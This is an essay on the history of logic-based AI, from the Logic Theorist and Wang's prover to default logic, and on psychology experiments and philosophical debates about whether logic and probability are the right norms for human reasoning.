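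The program started from the statement to be proved and worked backwards, using the axioms and whatever theorems it already had. It had three main methods:

- Substitution: find a known theorem that turns into the goal when one replaces its letters or rewrites its symbols by definition.
- Detachment: to prove B, find a known theorem "if A then B" and try to prove A.
- Chaining: to prove "if A then C", find a known theorem "if A then B" and try to prove "if B then C".

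One example is the theorem (p ⊃ ¬p) ⊃ ¬p, which means that a statement that implies its own denial is false. Here ⊃ means "if … then", ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or". One axiom of *Principia* is (p ∨ p) ⊃ p. Replacing p with ¬p gives (¬p ∨ ¬p) ⊃ ¬p. Since *Principia* defines "if p then q" as "not p, or q", the part in brackets can be rewritten as p ⊃ ¬p, which completes the proof. The hard part is picking the right axiom and substitution, and the program saved time by trying only theorems similar in form to the one it was trying to prove.

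The three researchers gave the program the first 52 theorems of *Principia*, and it proved 38. According to History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*, the program's proof of theorem 2.85 was new and better than the original. Most of the 14 failures came from limits on time or memory.

The number of theorems a program proves is weak evidence of whether people prove them the same way. Newell and Simon tested this more directly with their next program, the General Problem Solver. They asked students to transform one logical expression into another by a fixed list of rules, thinking aloud as they worked, and then compared the transcripts with the program's record of its own steps.

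The program used means-ends analysis, which finds a difference between the current state and the goal, picks an operation that reduces differences of that kind, and repeats. If the operation cannot yet be applied, making it applicable becomes a new goal. For example, to turn R · (¬P ⊃ Q) into (Q ∨ P) · R, where the dot means "and", the program first swaps the two halves because R is on the wrong side. The other half has ⊃ where the target has ∨, so the program applies the rule that rewrites one as the other and gets P ∨ Q. It then swaps P and Q to reach the target.

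In 1961 Newell and Simon published one such comparison. The student and the program agreed in many places, but the student went back to reconsider an earlier step, which the program had no mechanism to do. On this measure, a program would be a worse theory of the students if it found a quick valid route that no student took. Newell and Simon therefore tried to leave out abilities that people lack, such as very rapid arithmetic.

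### Wang's systematic procedure

In the summer of 1958, the logician Hao Wang programmed an IBM 704 to prove theorems by a fixed procedure, with no interest in whether it resembled human reasoning. *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (Wang, 1960) describes the procedure in full. It works on lines of formulas with an arrow in the middle. A line is valid if, whenever every formula to the left of the arrow is true, at least one formula to the right is true. Each rule removes one logical symbol and produces one or two simpler lines. The original line is valid exactly when all the lines produced from it are valid. When only letters remain, a line is valid if some letter appears on both sides of the arrow.

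Theorem 2.45 of *Principia* says that if "P or Q" is false, then P is false. The proof takes three steps:

1. ¬(P ∨ Q) → ¬P becomes → ¬P, P ∨ Q
2. which becomes P → P ∨ Q
3. which becomes P → P, Q

P is on both sides, so the theorem is proved. The procedure can also show that an argument is invalid. Write D for "the server is down" and F for "the page fails". The engineer's argument is D ⊃ F, F → D, and removing ⊃ leaves two lines, F, F → D and F → D, D. Neither line has a letter on both sides of the arrow, so the argument is invalid. Both lines fail when F is true and D is false, as on the night of the loose cable. The Logic Theorist could only fail to find a proof of such an argument, but Wang's program could show that no proof existed.

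| | Logic Theorist | Wang's program |
|---|---|---|
| First 52 theorems | 38 proved | All proved, in under 5 minutes |
| Theorem 2.45 | Proved in 12 minutes | Proved in about 3 seconds |
| Theorem 2.31 | No proof after 23 minutes | Proved in about 6 seconds |

Wang's program proved all of the more than 200 theorems in the first five chapters in about 37 minutes. Reading and printing took most of that time, and the proving took less than three minutes. Another of his programs proved 139 of the 158 theorems in the next five chapters, which also involve "all", "some" and identity. By November 1959 an improved version proved all 158 in about four minutes.

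The Logic Theorist ran on a different computer, so the running times depend on the machines as well as the methods. Wang expected readers to call the comparison unfair because the two approaches were so different, but he thought it revealed "a fundamental inadequacy" in the heuristic approach. Newell, Shaw and Simon had defended heuristics by citing an automatic procedure that would need thousands of years to prove theorem 2.45. Wang answered that they had picked a particularly inefficient procedure for comparison, since his own needed less than a quarter of a second of computing. He added that "heuristic" was supposed to mean the art of discovery but often just meant a method that might not work.

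Wang was right about efficiency on these theorems. But his results don't count against the Logic Theorist as a model of human problem solving, because such a model should be slow where people are slow and fail where they fail. Testing this requires data on which theorems people find hard, which Wang's timings don't provide.

Wang's procedure also had limits. For one formula with 13 occurrences of "if and only if", a complete proof took about 16,000 lines. In the full logic of "all" and "some", no procedure can settle every case, and a search for a proof that doesn't exist may never stop. Wang expected strategies to be more useful there. He doubted that machines would ever fully imitate mathematicians in advanced work, and he saw this as a reason to experiment, because a machine that handles masses of detail might try approaches unfamiliar to people. He also thought machines would become useful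 for checking proofs, as modern proof assistants do, sooner than for finding them.

One of Wang's experiments was less encouraging. He had the machine form statements itself and keep the interesting theorems. In an hour it formed and tested about 14,000 statements and stored about 1,000 theorems, far too many of them trivial. The machine could determine that a statement followed logically, but Wang's crude tests could not identify which theorems were interesting.

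### Conclusions that new facts overturn

At the end of the 1950s the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed using logic for common sense as well as mathematics. A program would store what it knows as logical sentences and deduce from them what to do. This approach, later called logicism, had trouble with a property of entailment that logicians call monotonicity, which causes no problems in mathematics. *Defaults* (Brachman and Levesque, 2005) states that if a set of sentences entails a conclusion, so does every larger set that contains those sentences. This is because any situation that makes all the sentences in the larger set true also makes those in the smaller set true, and so makes the conclusion true.

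Everyday reasoning does not work like that. The usual example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* also uses, is a bird called Tweety. People who are told only that Tweety is a bird infer that Tweety flies, but they take it back when they learn that Tweety is a penguin. The encyclopedia's other example, inferring from wet streets that it has been raining, has the same form as the engineer's inference, and a further fact can undo that conclusion too.

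Classical logic can express what people know about birds and flying in two ways, and neither is satisfactory. "All birds fly" is false and contradicts the facts about penguins. "All birds fly except penguins, kiwis, birds with broken wings and so on" might be true if anyone could complete the list, but the program would then have to prove that Tweety is none of these before it could conclude that Tweety flies.

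Raymond Reiter's default logic (1980) adds a new kind of rule. As *Reiter’s logic for default reasoning* sets out, a default rule has a prerequisite, one or more justifications and a consequent. If the prerequisite holds and nothing rules out the justifications, one may conclude the consequent. The rule for birds is:

Bird(x) : Flies(x) / Flies(x)

In words, if x is a bird and it is consistent to suppose that x flies, we conclude that x flies. A default theory combines rules like this with ordinary facts. Suppose the facts are that Tweety is a bird and that no penguin flies. The prerequisite holds and nothing implies that Tweety doesn't fly, so the rule applies and we conclude that Tweety flies. If we add the fact that Tweety is a penguin, the facts entail that Tweety doesn't fly. The justification fails and the rule no longer applies, so we withdraw the earlier conclusion, but we don't have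 to delete a premise or treat the first inference as a mistake.

This brings the formal system closer to human practice and also changes how the system is judged. The default rule for birds sometimes leads from true premises to a false conclusion, so it fails the test of validity and has to be judged by a different one. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists several criteria for such logics, including how well they fit our intuitions, or at least the most entrenched ones, which is close to reflective endorsement.

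In 1987 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott published an example in which default logic and its main rivals fail to reach the conclusion that people do. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots at a person. The default is that things stay as they are unless something changes them. People conclude that the gun stayed loaded and the person died. But the formal rules equally allow that the gun became unloaded during the wait and the person stayed alive. Each story has one exception to the default, the death in the first and the unloading in the second, and the rules give no reason to prefer the first. Hanks and McDermott rejected the result because it was plainly not what anyone would conclude.

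### McDermott's criticism and the replies

McDermott had worked within the logicist programme, helping to develop non-monotonic logic, before he attacked it in "A Critique of Pure Reason" (1987). Logicists wanted to write down what a program should know before deciding how it would use that knowledge. McDermott argued that this makes sense only if a large part of thinking is deductive, because then one can work out what a program could conclude from the sentences before anyone writes it. He thought that most inferences were instead guesses at explanations, choices of plans and other steps that premises don't guarantee. For these, a list of sentences doesn't settle what a program should conclude, and he thought that non-monotonic logic had not solved this problem. Defaults also raised a computational problem, because a program must establish that the opposite can't be proved before applying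 one, and no general procedure can do that in the full logic of "all" and "some".

Some respondents thought McDermott's critique was too gentle. In *Searching Beyond Reason*, Bobrow and Stefik (1987) compared him to a child who has worked out that there is no Santa Claus and hopes somebody will find a flaw in the reasoning. In *Metacritique of Mcdermott's Critique of Pure Reason*, Hewitt (1986) called the analysis somewhat superficial and saw inconsistency as the deeper problem. Any large body of everyday knowledge is likely to contain a contradiction, and in classical logic a contradiction entails everything. McCarthy remained committed to logic, but in his *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986) he conceded that a leading attempt to formalise everyday physics was on the wrong track, and that it was not obvious how to set up a general logical framework for the subject.

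Jon Doyle, who had worked with McDermott on non-monotonic logic, made the most useful reply. Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, agreed that most reasoning is not deductive but thought McDermott's conclusion was too gloomy. Following Harman, he treated reasoning as an activity. Most valid inferences from what one believes are a waste of time, as Wang's thousand theorems had shown, so a reasoner has to choose which to make based on its goals as well as its beliefs. Two agents with the same beliefs could be "competent or comatose, depending on their motivations". On this account, the rule about birds is a preference for assuming that a bird flies. Researchers can then ask whether that preference is sensible for an agent with certain aims, and they can still specify a program's preferences and plans before they write it.

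McDermott's criticism doesn't apply to Wang's work, because a proof has to be deductive however people think in everyday life. But it is a strong argument against using validity as the only test of good reasoning. Doyle proposes replacing that test with rationality, which is also a normative standard but applies to what an agent does.

### Four standards for AI

In their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995), Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig sorted approaches to AI by whether they aim at thinking or at acting, and by whether they measure success against people or against an ideal of rationality:

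| | Like people | Rationally |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | The General Problem Solver, compared with transcripts of students | Wang's prover and the logicist programme |
| Acting | A machine that passes Turing's test | An agent that chooses the action it can expect to serve its goals best |

Default logic is hard to place in one cell because it is a theory of rational thinking that its designers tested against human intuitions. The left-hand column requires knowing how people actually reason, which psychologists began to study in the 1960s through experiments with logical puzzles.

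Russell and Norvig favoured acting rationally. They argued that it covers more than correct inference, since an agent must often act when it can't prove what is best, and pulling a hand off a hot stove by reflex works better than first deducing that one should. But judging whether an action is rational doesn't require judging the reasoning behind it. The on-call engineer who checks the server first acts sensibly whether she worked out that it was probably down or simply affirmed the consequent.

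## 1966 to 2011: how people reason, and whether their departures from logic are errors

In 1966 the English psychologist Peter Wason described a four-card puzzle that most educated adults get wrong by the rules of logic. Over the next 25 years, psychologists found similar failures with syllogisms, simple conditionals and probabilities. Most of these findings have held up in later experiments. But psychologists and philosophers still disagree about whether the participants made mistakes, because they don't agree on which norm applies or what gives it authority.

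### Wason's four cards

In Wason's selection task, every card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The participant sees four cards, showing D, K, 3 and 7, and is given the rule that if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other. The participant must choose only the cards that need to be turned over to find out whether the rule is true of these four.

The logical answer is D and 7, because only a D paired with a number other than 3 would break the rule. The D card might have the wrong number on its back, and the 7 might have a D. Turning over the 3 would not help, because the rule allows any letter to go with a 3. Among 128 participants in early experiments, 46% chose the equivalents of D and 3, 33% chose D alone, and 4% chose D and 7.

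Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird (2017), in *The Wason Selection Task*, pooled 228 later experiments and compared four standard selections: D; D and 3; D, 3 and 7; and D and 7. With abstract rules like Wason's, the correct pair, D and 7, made up 19% of these selections, well above the early figure but still a small minority. It rose to 29% with rules about everyday matters, such as destinations and means of transport, and to 64% with deontic rules, which concern what people must or may do. In one deontic task, participants look for people who might be breaking the rule that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. Most choose to check the beer drinker's age and the under-age person's drink. People's difficulty with letters and numbers therefore doesn't come from a general inability to look for counterexamples.

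Ragni and colleagues counted at least 15 theories of these results and called the number embarrassing. *50 years of the selection task* (Khemlani, 2018) summarises a later version of their analysis, in which intuition leads people to the cards that match the rule and deliberation leads them to possible counterexamples. Johnson-Laird helped devise the theory that their analysis favours, so it would be good to see a rival reach the same result.

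People's choices can also conflict with what they accept a moment later. Wason and Johnson-Laird interviewed participants who had not selected the 7 and showed them that it had a D on its back. Many agreed that this card made the rule false, yet some still didn't want to select it.

### Believable conclusions

Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, tested whether people judge an argument by its logic or by whether they believe its conclusion. In one example, the premises were that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive. It follows that some cigarettes are not addictive, which few people believe. Nearly everyone believes that some addictive things are not cigarettes, but this doesn't follow, because the premises could both be true even if the only addictive things were expensive cigarettes.

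In the first experiment, 24 undergraduates each read four passages of about 80 words with premises of this kind hidden in them. The researchers told them to assume that the passages were true and to answer "yes" only if the conclusion necessarily followed. Two further experiments used 64 and 32 students. The figures are the percentages of conclusions that they accepted:

| | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
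|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 92 | 46 | 92 | 8 |
| Experiment 2 | 86 | 62 | 66 | 13 |
| Experiment 3 | 91 | 53 | 67 | 6 |

Both logic and belief affected the answers, and belief mattered more when the argument was invalid. In the third experiment, the researchers repeated at the end of the instructions that students should say "yes" if, and only if, the conclusion followed. Students still accepted 67% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions, so vague instructions are unlikely to explain the result.

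Evans and colleagues considered three explanations of why belief had a stronger effect on invalid arguments. People may accept conclusions they agree with and check the logic only of the others. They may misunderstand logical necessity and accept a believable conclusion because the premises don't rule it out. Or the materials may be responsible, since other students had rated the "unbelievable" conclusions only about a point below the middle of a seven-point scale. Newstead, Pollard and colleagues, in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, treat the first two as the main explanations.

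Belief bias has replicated well. *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias* (Robison and Unsworth, 2016) found it in 157 participants, who were slower and less accurate when validity and believability conflicted.

The students' spoken explanations suggest that they approached the problems in different ways. Among those who explained their answers in the second experiment, 24 of the 29 who accepted a valid but unbelievable conclusion mentioned both premises, compared with one of the 19 who rejected it. People's accounts of their own reasons can be rationalisations, but the difference is large. The students also do not divide neatly into logical and illogical ones. In the third experiment, each student judged two valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, and their answer to one gave almost no information about their answer to the other. Of the 16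 who accepted one argument, 9 accepted the other, compared with 8 of the 16 who rejected the first.

### Premises that undo an inference

In studies where participants have no prior beliefs about the sentences, between 89% and 100% accept modus ponens, the step from "if A then B" and "A" to "B". *Suppressing valid inferences with conditionals* (Byrne, 1989) showed that adding a premise can make people less likely to accept it. In one example, participants were told that if a woman has an essay to write, she will study late in the library, and that she has an essay to write. Almost everyone accepted the conclusion that she will study late in the library. When the premises also included "if the library stays open, she will study late in the library", only 38% accepted it.

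Classical entailment is monotonic, so the extra premise should have made no difference. But it reminds people that the library might be closed, and they withdraw the conclusion, much as they do when they learn that Tweety is a penguin.

The same sensitivity can bring people closer to logic. Suppose we tell someone that the page fails if the server is down, that it also fails if a cable is loose, and that it has failed. Fewer people will infer that the server is down than if we hadn't mentioned the cable. Premises that mention an alternative cause tend to suppress affirming the consequent without affecting modus ponens, although there are fewer data on this.

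Cariani and Rips, in *Conditionals, Context, and the Suppression Effect*, reviewed experiments that explicitly asked people whether the conclusion follows. Typically, about half of participants accepted modus ponens when given a premise like the one about opening hours. Chan and Chua (1994), in *Suppression of Valid Inferences*, and Neth and Beller (1999), in *How knowledge interferes with reasoning*, also found the effect, so it has replicated, although Byrne's 38% acceptance rate is at the low end.

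Cariani and Rips explain it while keeping classical validity. In their account, "if A then B" is true when B holds in every situation under consideration in which A holds. At first nobody is considering a closed library, so the first premise is acceptable. Modus ponens remains valid after the added premise brings closed libraries into consideration, but the participants have in effect stopped accepting the first premise.

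### The Linda problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, took their norm from probability theory. They described Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second option won 85% of the votes. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, and so

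P(teller and feminist) ≤ P(teller)

whatever Linda is like. Violating this rule is known as the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was that people judge how well a description represents Linda and answer as if that were its probability.

The students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. To test this, the researchers asked 119 others to rate each statement separately from 1 to 9, so that nobody had a reason to read one as excluding the other, and 82% rated the conjunction higher. When the researchers reworded the simpler option to make clear that it covered both feminist and non-feminist bank tellers, 57% of 75 students still made the error. When 60 students chose which statement to bet $10 on, 56% chose the conjunction.

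Some of the experiments come closer to testing reflective endorsement. The researchers gave 58 students a correct argument based on class inclusion and an incorrect one based on Linda's resemblance to a feminist, and asked which was more convincing. The incorrect one was chosen by 65%. Yet in interviews, most statistically untrained participants didn't defend their answers, and one who had accepted the rule said, "I thought you only asked for my opinion." A group of 24 doctors who had made the same error about patients' symptoms mostly seemed surprised and dismayed when the researchers pointed it out. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the error on the rating version.

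The finding replicates in some versions of the problem but not others. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, ran a preregistered study of 1,032 people. Each person gave one estimate of how many out of 100 people like Linda fit a description. The average was 9.9 for bank tellers and 18.8 for bank tellers and feminists. Changing the wording to "bank tellers and are feminists", to rule out reading "and" as "or", made no real difference. But a similar description of a man called James produced no effect. The study also compared estimates from different people, so no one contradicted themselves as the 85% did.

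*Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making* (Marshall and Meins, 2026) cites a study in which the error rate fell to 22% when people estimated frequencies. In the paper's own experiment with 76 adults, thinking aloud reduced errors about people's characters but not about draws of poker chips.

People's answers to the Linda problem provide several human standards for judging an AI model's reasoning. A model that called the feminist bank teller more probable would agree with most of the students but disagree with most of the trained ones, and it would give an answer that the doctors regretted giving to a similar question.

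### Cohen's argument from intuition

The Oxford philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued in 1981 that experiments like these could not show people to be irrational. His argument depends on how norms of reasoning can be justified. He adopted Goodman's method of adjusting rules and inferences to each other until they agree, a state philosophers call reflective equilibrium. Cohen applied this method to the intuitions of ordinary people, meaning their untutored inclinations to judge that one thing does or doesn't follow from another.

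Cohen then compared reasoning with grammar. Speakers make slips when they are tired or distracted, but linguists work out the grammar of a language from what its speakers find acceptable, so it would be odd for a linguist to say that all English speakers have English grammar wrong. Cohen thought that psychologists likewise need a theory of people's competence, the underlying ability that their performance may not always reflect. In his view, that theory and the normative theory idealise the same intuitions, so they cannot conflict.

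Cohen accepted that people give wrong answers. He attributed some to conditions that create an illusion, as he thought Wason's cards did, and others to a lack of mathematical education. In the remaining cases, he thought the experimenters had applied the wrong norm or misapplied the right one.

The philosopher Stephen Stich and the psychologist Richard Nisbett had already attacked the first step in 1980, arguing that people can reach reflective equilibrium on a bad rule. Many gamblers believe that a number that hasn't come up for a long time is due, and they accept both the general rule and the bets it recommends. Stich and Nisbett found the rule in a nineteenth-century logic textbook by Henry Coppée, who taught that the longer a face of a die fails to appear, the more likely it becomes. Coppée had presumably thought about the rule, so if equilibrium were enough to justify it, it would be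 justified for him.

A defender of Cohen can answer that Coppée wasn't in equilibrium, because he would also have agreed that dice have no memory, which conflicts with the gambler's rule. This may be right, but then equilibrium can't mean whatever ordinary people settle on, since that can include the gambler's rule. If it means what they would settle on after meeting every relevant argument, including those of probability theory, it is no longer untutored. An experiment can then show that ordinary people fall short of it, as the doctors did when they violated a principle they had accepted.

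Cohen's second step has a similar weakness. Even if reflective equilibrium fixes the norms, people reach it by rejecting some of their intuitions, and the habits behind those intuitions may remain. The tendency to judge "feminist bank teller" more likely than "bank teller" could be a stable feature of how people think, and so part of any good theory of their competence, even though they reject that judgement on reflection. Grammar has no comparable gap, because there are no outside facts for a community's grammar to get wrong, as there are about how many bank tellers are feminists.

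Keith Stanovich and Richard West tested explanations like Cohen's by studying individual differences in reasoning. If errors were only slips of performance, they should be scattered at random. Stanovich and West found instead that people who did well on one reasoning task tended to do well on others, and that correct answers often went with higher scores on tests of general ability. Klauer, Stahl and Erdfelder (2007) cite this result for the selection task, where participants who choose the logically correct cards are among those with the highest ability scores.

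Stanovich and West also thought that the pattern helps to show which norm is right, because it would be strange for the most able participants to be the ones who follow a wrong norm. The pattern did not hold on some problems about base rates, where more able participants were no more likely to give the answer that experimenters counted as correct. This gives critics of that norm some support.

I find the argument against random slips persuasive, but the argument about norms is weaker.

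People score higher on ability tests when they set aside what they know and take each question as the examiner meant it. People who can do this will also tend to find the examiner's answer to a card puzzle, whether or not that answer is the best way to test a rule in ordinary life.

### Card selection as gathering information

*A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection* (Oaksford and Chater, 1994) argued that psychologists had judged Wason's participants by the wrong standard. The usual standard follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists can falsify general laws but never prove them, and so should look for cases that might falsify them. Oaksford and Chater proposed that people choose the evidence they expect to be most informative.

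Their example is the hypothesis that eating tripe makes people feel sick. We can question someone who has eaten tripe, someone who hasn't, someone who feels sick or someone who feels well. These correspond to the D, K, 3 and 7 cards. The rival hypothesis is that tripe and sickness are unrelated. Uncertainty between the hypotheses is

I = −Σ P(H) log₂ P(H)

where the sum runs over the hypotheses. It equals one bit when two hypotheses are equally likely and zero when one is certain. The expected information from a question is the uncertainty beforehand minus the average uncertainty after the answer, weighted by how likely each answer is.

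Say that the two hypotheses start out equally likely, that one person in ten eats tripe, and that one in ten of the others feels sick anyway. The expected gains are:

| Person questioned | Card | Expected gain in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Has eaten tripe | D | 0.76 |
| Feels sick | 3 | 0.16 |
| Feels well | 7 | 0.05 |
| Hasn't eaten tripe | K | 0 |

A person who feels well could refute the hypothesis by turning out to have eaten tripe. But so few people eat tripe that the answer will probably be no, and we will have learned almost nothing. We can expect to learn more by asking a sick person. This order matches the popularity of D and 3 in Wason's task. It depends on both properties being rare, which Oaksford and Chater argue is usual for properties in causal claims. If half of people ate tripe and half of the others felt sick anyway, asking the person who feels well would yield 0.31 bits and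 asking the sick person only 0.02.

Oaksford and Chater's model is a good account of how to test a hypothesis about a population, but Wason's instructions concern only four cards on a table. Of those four, only D and 7 can show whether the rule holds, and seeing this doesn't require Popper's philosophy of science. The model shows that a sensible habit could produce the common choice, but it doesn't show that this choice answers Wason's question.

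They specified the kind of rationality they were claiming, following the psychologist John Anderson in separating normative rationality (reasoning according to the right rules) from adaptive rationality (behaving in a way that suits one's environment). A participant can be adaptively rational without calculating anything or being able to defend the choice. *Optimal data selection*, a later restatement of the theory, nevertheless describes the most common card selections as rational by a Bayesian standard.

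### Different readings of the same task

Keith Stenning and Michiel van Lambalgen argued that the problem starts earlier, when participants interpret the task. Before people can reason about Wason's cards, they must decide whether the rule allows exceptions, whether it concerns only these four cards, and whether they may look at one card before choosing the next. When Stenning and van Lambalgen talked participants through the task, many struggled with questions like these. Someone who expects to turn the cards one at a time might reasonably start with the D and leave the 7 for later.

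The beer rule removes most of these difficulties. A drinker who turns out to be 16 has broken the rule, but the rule still applies, and one person's violation has no bearing on whether the next person has broken it. In the abstract task, a single card that doesn't fit the rule makes it false. Stenning and van Lambalgen concluded that the two versions are different logical problems, so better performance on the beer version doesn't show that familiar content makes people more logical.

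They explained Byrne's results with a logic similar to Reiter's default logic. A listener takes the first premise to mean that if the woman has an essay to write, and nothing unusual is going on, she will study late in the library. Without evidence of anything unusual, the listener assumes that nothing unusual is going on and draws the conclusion. The second premise raises the possibility that the library is closed, so the listener now needs to know that it is open, which no premise states. On this reading, people who withdraw the conclusion are reasoning correctly in a non-monotonic logic. Cariani and Rips judge the participants similarly but keep classical validity, so suppression alone doesn't show which logic people use.

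Almost any answer is correct under some reading of the question, so the claim that people read a question differently needs its own evidence. In 1980, Tversky and Kahneman asked 93 people to rank possible results if Björn Borg reached the next Wimbledon final, and 72% ranked "lose the first set but win the match" above "lose the first set". They might have taken the second phrase to mean losing both the first set and the match. To test this, the researchers showed 56 other people sequences of won and lost sets and asked which fitted each description. Nearly all of them read both phrases in the standard way, so the charitable interpretation fails here, though interviews give it more support in Wason's task.

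### Limited time and limited computing

Another objection to logic as a norm is that nobody has the time to meet it. Herbert Simon, who had built the Logic Theorist, argued from the 1950s that people have limited information, time and computing power. They therefore "satisfice", taking the first option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. Simon called this bounded rationality. Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues later argued that simple heuristics can do better than elaborate calculation in environments that suit them.

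In *What Should the Logic Formalizing Human Cognition Look Like?*, Rudnicki and Łukowski (2024) use the philosopher Carl Hempel's raven paradox to illustrate the problem with ignoring such limits. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven". A white dog fits the second statement, so it seems to be evidence for the first. But an animal that studied ravens by inspecting dogs would waste its time. This is a fair objection to gathering evidence that way, but classical logic doesn't require anyone to do so.

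In 2020, Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out resource-rational analysis, which turns Simon's idea into a calculation. The best way to think about a problem is the one whose expected benefit most exceeds the effort it takes. Belief bias could follow from this rule. Suppose that checking an argument takes one unit of effort and always shows whether its conclusion is true, and that accepting a falsehood or rejecting a truth does as much harm as spending ten units of effort. If 5% of the believable conclusions a person meets are false, accepting them unchecked does 0.5 units of harm on average, which is less than the effort of checking. If 60% of the unbelievable ones are false, accepting them unchecked does 6 units of harm on average and rejecting them unchecked does 4, so checking is better. A reasoner who follows this policy will scrutinise only conclusions that sound wrong, as the first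 of Evans and colleagues' explanations supposes.

The policy is sensible for someone who wants true beliefs without too much effort. But it still gives wrong answers in the experiment, where students were asked what follows from the premises and told to take their time. A habit can therefore be resource-rational even when a particular answer it produces is wrong. To show that a habit is resource-rational, researchers also need to measure the time and effort that reasoning takes independently of the behaviour they are trying to explain. Otherwise, they can choose figures that make almost any shortcut look optimal.

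### Psychology without norms

In 2011 Jonathan Evans, who had co-written the belief-bias study, and Shira Elqayam proposed that psychologists stop judging reasoning by norms altogether. They opposed what they called normativism, the idea that human thinking reflects a normative system such as logic or probability theory, and that researchers should measure and judge it against that system.

Their main complaint was that researchers who have several norms to choose from pick the one that fits the data, and so infer an "ought" from an "is". In their view, Oaksford and Chater had done this by concluding that most people's card choices are rational because a Bayesian model fits them, and Stanovich and West had done something similar with the choices of the most able participants.

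Elqayam and Evans also thought that norms distort research. Psychologists keep giving puzzles to untrained people because the puzzles have a correct answer, and neglect questions that don't. Some assume that participants who answer correctly deliberated and that those who answer incorrectly relied on intuition, although people can guess correctly or deliberate at length and still be wrong. Elqayam and Evans didn't object to using logic or probability to describe reasoning. A psychologist can claim that people interpret "if" in terms of conditional probability without claiming that they should.

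Several replies appeared alongside their article. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz accepted that nobody can derive a norm from behaviour, but argued that we can base norms on whether a way of reasoning tends to lead to true conclusions, which doesn't depend on how many people reason that way. Stanovich replied that normative models remain useful in research on judgment and decisions. Their use is easiest to see where mistakes can do serious harm. For example, a hospital that learns how its doctors estimate the probability of symptoms will also want to know whether the estimates are accurate.

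Any account of how people reason has to idealise, if only to decide when two mental processes count as the same kind of inference. Melis (2026), in *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*, argues that this idealisation relies on a normative standard, which makes a purely descriptive account difficult. This is a good argument against dropping norms from theory altogether, but a standard used to classify inferences needn't also be used to evaluate them. A psychologist can classify the engineer's step as affirming the consequent and leave open whether she should have taken it.

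Theodora Achourioti, Andrew Fugard and Keith Stenning argued that psychologists could stop grading participants and still study norms, because participants have norms of their own. Someone who treats Byrne's premises as a story to make sense of has a different aim from someone who treats them as a logic exercise, and each can fail by their own standards. A purely statistical record of the doctors' answers would miss their dismay. To explain it, a psychologist has to mention the rule the doctors thought they were following.

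## 1984 to the present: whether logic tells anyone what to believe

Psychologists who disagree about which norm fits Wason's card task mostly assume that logic, if it is the right norm, tells people what to conclude. Gilbert Harman questioned this in *Logic and Reasoning* (1984), arguing that logical principles "are not directly rules of belief revision".

Entailment holds regardless of what anyone believes, while a theory of reasoning, in Harman's sense, is advice on which beliefs to add, keep or drop, given those one already has. Modus ponens has no exceptions because it concerns only what follows from what, but there would be many exceptions to a rule that people should infer the conclusion whenever they believe the premises.

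Harman argued that the rules of deduction determine whether something is a proof, but that nobody could construct one just by following them. The Logic Theorist, for instance, worked backwards from the theorem, although the finished proof runs forwards from the axioms. In *Notes on Practical Reasoning*, Harman held that probability theory and decision theory, like logic, are not theories of the reasoning process.

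Logic can still be connected to reasoning without being a theory of it. Harman's challenge is to state that connection in a form that has no counterexamples. He also doubted that logic bears on reasoning in any way that other subjects don't. Someone who believes that a thing is red ought to believe that it is coloured, just as someone who believes "A and B" ought to believe A, yet the step from red to coloured doesn't depend on logical form. Defenders of logic can concede this second point and ask how reasoning is connected to necessary consequence in general. The concession makes little difference to judging a piece of reasoning, since both steps lead from truth to truth.

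### Two simple principles and four objections

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy starts from two principles that seem to capture what logic requires of a believer:

- Implication: if a person's beliefs entail something, that person ought to believe it.
- Consistency: a person ought to avoid having inconsistent beliefs.

The thought behind both is that if all of someone's beliefs are true, everything they entail is also true, and if the beliefs are inconsistent, at least one is false.

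In classical logic, the first principle leads to the second. Suppose the engineer believes that the page won't load if the server is down, that the server is down, and that the page is loading. The first two beliefs entail that the page is not loading, so by the implication principle she ought to believe that. She would then believe and disbelieve the same thing, which nobody ought to do. Most of the debate has therefore concerned the implication principle, and philosophers have raised four objections to it, largely drawn from Harman.

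The objection from belief revision is that people often ought to give up a premise. When the engineer opens the page and sees it load, the implication principle requires her to believe that it has failed, because her other two beliefs entail this. She should instead conclude that the server is up, or that the page no longer depends on it. The philosopher John Broome added that every statement entails itself, so the principle implies that people ought to believe whatever they already believe, including a rumour they accepted for no reason.

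The objection from clutter is that most consequences of a belief are useless. Steinberger (2017), in *Consequence and normative guidance*, gives the example that believing Vienna is the capital of Austria commits someone to infinitely many consequences, such as that Vienna is the capital of Austria or Stalin was a lizard. A person who tried to infer them all would have no time for anything else. Harman thought that reasoners have a positive duty to avoid this, which he called clutter avoidance.

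The principle also demands too much. It implies that anyone who accepts the axioms of arithmetic ought to believe every theorem that follows from them, even one whose shortest proof has more steps than there are protons in the visible universe. If people ought to do only what they can do, the principle is false. The consistency principle has the same problem, because an inconsistency can be as hard to find as a proof.

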